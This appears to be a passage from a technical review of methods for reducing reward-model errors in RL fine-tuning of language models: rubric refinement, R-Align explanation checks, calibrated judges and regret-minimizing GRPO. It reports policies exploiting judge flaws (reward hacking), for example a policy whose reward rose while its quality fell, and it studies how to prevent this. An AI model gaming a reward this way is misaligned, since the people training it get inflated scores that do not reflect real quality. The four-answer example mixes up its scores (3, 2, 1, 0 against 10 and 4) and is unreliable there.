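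The "good" answers below came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where 16 strong models supplied them. Accuracy is agreement with GPT-4.1's own preferences on pairs from Qwen3-8B (high-reward) or from the starting policy (low-reward). Ties count as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubric is worse than chance. The last three columns show the trained policies' win rates against Qwen3-8B.

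| Pairs used to refine the rubric | High-reward accuracy | Low-reward accuracy | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

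The best-controlled comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because both use the same number of pairs and the same model to write the rubric. The great pair raised accuracy in the high-reward region by 3.6 points and lowered it in the low-reward region by 1.2, and the policies got better in all three columns. This is what the theory predicts. On a second set of general prompts, though, the win rate rose only from 32.8% to 33.1%.

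The last two rows fit the theory less well. Varied answers slightly lowered accuracy in the high-reward region and raised it in the low-reward region, but the policies improved again. With 1,000 prompts, accuracy differences of about a point could be chance, so these rows don't refute the theory. They do show that accuracy in the high-reward region isn't the only thing that changed.

The great answers also contain more knowledge, so a rubric based on them can include facts the policy might not have known, such as that a patient needs a scan. Training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, with no reward, gave a win rate of 25.8% on health, almost as high as training with the rubric from one great pair. Refining rubrics on pairs of one excellent and one poor answer could separate the two explanations, because these pairs would contain the same knowledge but wouldn't require fine distinctions.

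Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the policies, as in gold-model experiments, so that disagreement between labeller and judge couldn't affect the comparison. HealthBench provides a more independent check. Scores there were 0.291 with one good pair, 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four varied pairs. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then declined on both measures, while those trained with four varied pairs didn't decline until much later.

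The rubrics had little advantage over an ordinary reward model when both used one pair per prompt. On health, the rubric from one great pair led to a win rate of 26.5%, compared with 26.8% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the starting policy's answers. The rubric did somewhat better on HealthBench (0.316 against 0.304). The larger gains came with more pairs, but there is no Bradley–Terry model trained on four pairs per prompt for comparison. GPT-4.1 also wrote a whole list of criteria for each rubric but only a one-word choice for each label.

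### Right verdicts for the right reasons

A preference label shows which answer is better but not why. Suppose a user describes a humiliating presentation, and the better of two replies is kind and also uses bullet points. A judge that picks it because of the bullet points still counts as correct, but during policy training it will overrate any answer with bullet points. The error e(y) does not show up in the labelled pair, only once the policy starts to exploit it.

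*R-Align* addresses this for judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. For each training pair, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation, based either on the label or on comments by human annotators. A second model then checks whether the judge's explanation includes the decisive points in the reference. The judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and its explanation passes this check, whereas the baseline requires only a right verdict.

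A judge's fidelity score is the share of test pairs on which it passes both tests. The idea came from comparing two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, their label accuracy was almost the same (74.7% and 74.1%), but their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward rose throughout.

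Across seven judges, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy. The pattern was similar on two other benchmarks. But much of the difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The fidelity score identified a bad judge that label accuracy did not, which is useful, but six judges are too few to show that it is the better guide in general.

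The training results are a more controlled test. The policy was Qwen3-8B, and the last column averages eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. Before training, the policy averaged 53.9.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
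| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Adding reasons improved the policy by 2.1 points with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger one. The smaller judge gives the clearer evidence because its label accuracy barely changed, so more accurate verdicts can't explain the gain. With that judge, the policy gained 4.9 points on WildBench, a test of conversation, but lost 3.4 on instruction following.

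These comparisons don't isolate the new loss, because only one of the two training methods used Gemini 3 Pro's explanations. A fairer baseline would give both judges the same explanations, for example by first training the verdict-only judge to imitate them. Another would use the money spent on the explanations to label more pairs. Without such baselines, the gain could come as much from the stronger model's knowledge as from checking the reasons.

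### Probabilities as rewards

The decision-based loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, aim for scores that can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, takes a maths problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right, without access to the reference answer.

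They ask the judge the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because language models often favour an option for its position. Then they adjust the probabilities with a two-parameter formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers by other language models. The judge stays frozen during policy training. They use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so the size of the gaps between scores affects how the policy is updated.

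Random rewards can improve Qwen models on maths, so a gain alone would prove little about the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B under several rewards with otherwise identical settings, including one that gave each answer 0 or 1 by a virtual coin flip. They tested the policies on 500 held-out problems:

| Reward | Correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | |
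| Random | 72.8% | 0.65 points |
| Same Qwen model, ordinary output probabilities | 75.5% | 3.35 points |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 4.65 points |
| Reference answers | 76.9% | 4.75 points |

The calibrated judge beat the random reward by 4 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 6), so the information in the reward clearly helped. It also did as well as the reference answers. The evidence that it is better than the same model's ordinary output probabilities is weaker, because that gap was 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Each reward had only one training run.

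Even a clear gap there wouldn't have shown that calibration matters, because both judges went through the same adjustment with the same labels. They differed in an earlier stage of training, when the calibrated judge learned to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The experiment didn't include the calibrated judge without its final adjustment as a control. That version would probably have done about as well, because the fitted formula turns a raw 90% into about 85% and a raw 10% into about 6%, so the difference between the two scores barely changes. Calibration also had almost no correlation with policy quality in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

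Since every problem had a known answer, Agnihotri and Kapoor could use the training logs to measure the judge's errors on the policy's 25,600 answers. The mean squared error was 0.077 for the calibrated judge and 0.106 for the ordinary output probabilities. This approximates the variance of the reward error under the trained policy, which is the main term of the decision-based loss when errors are small. The policy trained with the lower-error judge was better, as expected, but with only two judges this may be a coincidence. The difference in results was small partly because in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better scores could change little.

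Calibration also didn't carry over to harder problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, with a reward that also gave partial credit for correct steps. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when reference answers were used. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the formula on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which would again require labels for the kind of problems the policy is training on.

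They haven't yet trained a policy with an ordinary scalar reward model for comparison, which would give direct evidence about the value of benchmark accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2, a public scalar model, ranked 95% of pairs correctly on RM-Bench, against 89% for the calibrated judge. But it was less accurate than the judge at deciding whether a single answer was correct (67% against 74%).

### Hedging against the reward model's errors

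All the methods so far try to improve the reward model. Wang and colleagues leave it unchanged and choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, assuming the errors in a prompt's scores total at most δ. They measure regret against the best policy for the same set of true scores.

They start from a more general problem, in which users disagree and the uncertainty is about the whole distribution of their rewards. But a policy's expected reward depends only on the average over users, so the problem reduces to uncertainty about one average score per answer. If r_i is the score of answer i and π_i its probability, the worst-case regret is

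$$\delta + \max_i\left(r_i - \delta\pi_i\right) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i$$

The worst case adds the whole error δ to a single high-scoring answer that the policy seldom gives. The best defence is to give some probability to each answer whose score is close to the top answer's. Standard robust optimization instead maximizes the reward in the worst case. In that case, the error lowers the score of the policy's most likely answer, and the best defence is to spread probability evenly.

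The four-answer example shows the difference. The scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, reward model A swaps the answers worth 10 and 4, and reward model B puts the best answer first but reverses the rest. With δ = 4:

| Policy | Probabilities, in order of score | True value under A | True value under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 | 10 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 58%, 33%, 8%, 0% | 5.9 | 6.8 |
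| Highest worst-case reward | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Hedging improves results when the top-ranked answer is wrong but makes them much worse when it is right. Minimizing regret does better than maximizing the worst-case reward in both cases, because it still uses the reward model's ranking.

A language model has far too many possible answers for this calculation, so Wang and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with a smooth version and estimate it from the answers sampled for each prompt. The result is ordinary GRPO with a bonus added to each score:

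$$r(y) + \delta\,\sigma(y), \qquad \sigma(y)\;\propto\; e^{\left(r(y)-\delta\pi(y)\right)/\tau}$$

The constant τ sets how closely the smooth version follows the true maximum. A smaller τ makes the smooth version more accurate but harder to estimate from a few samples. The bonus is largest for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, which keeps the policy from settling on one answer too early. The allowed error δ also grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable there. There is no separate KL penalty.

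This kind of hedge works best for near-ties. Suppose a prompt has eight possible answers, and the reward model wrongly scores one of them ten points above the other seven, which it scores equally. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives that answer every time unless δ is at least 70, because hedging would mean guessing which of the other seven is the good one. The bonus can even speed up the policy's move towards a rare, overrated answer.

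The method reached a higher peak gold reward than ordinary GRPO by changing how the policy was trained, without new labels or changes to how the reward model was fitted. Maximizing the worst-case reward did worse than even PPO, so caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. A simple bonus for varied answers would be a useful further control, because it would also keep the policy from settling early.

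Developers without a gold model can't see when the peak comes, so for them it matters just as much how slowly quality declines afterwards.
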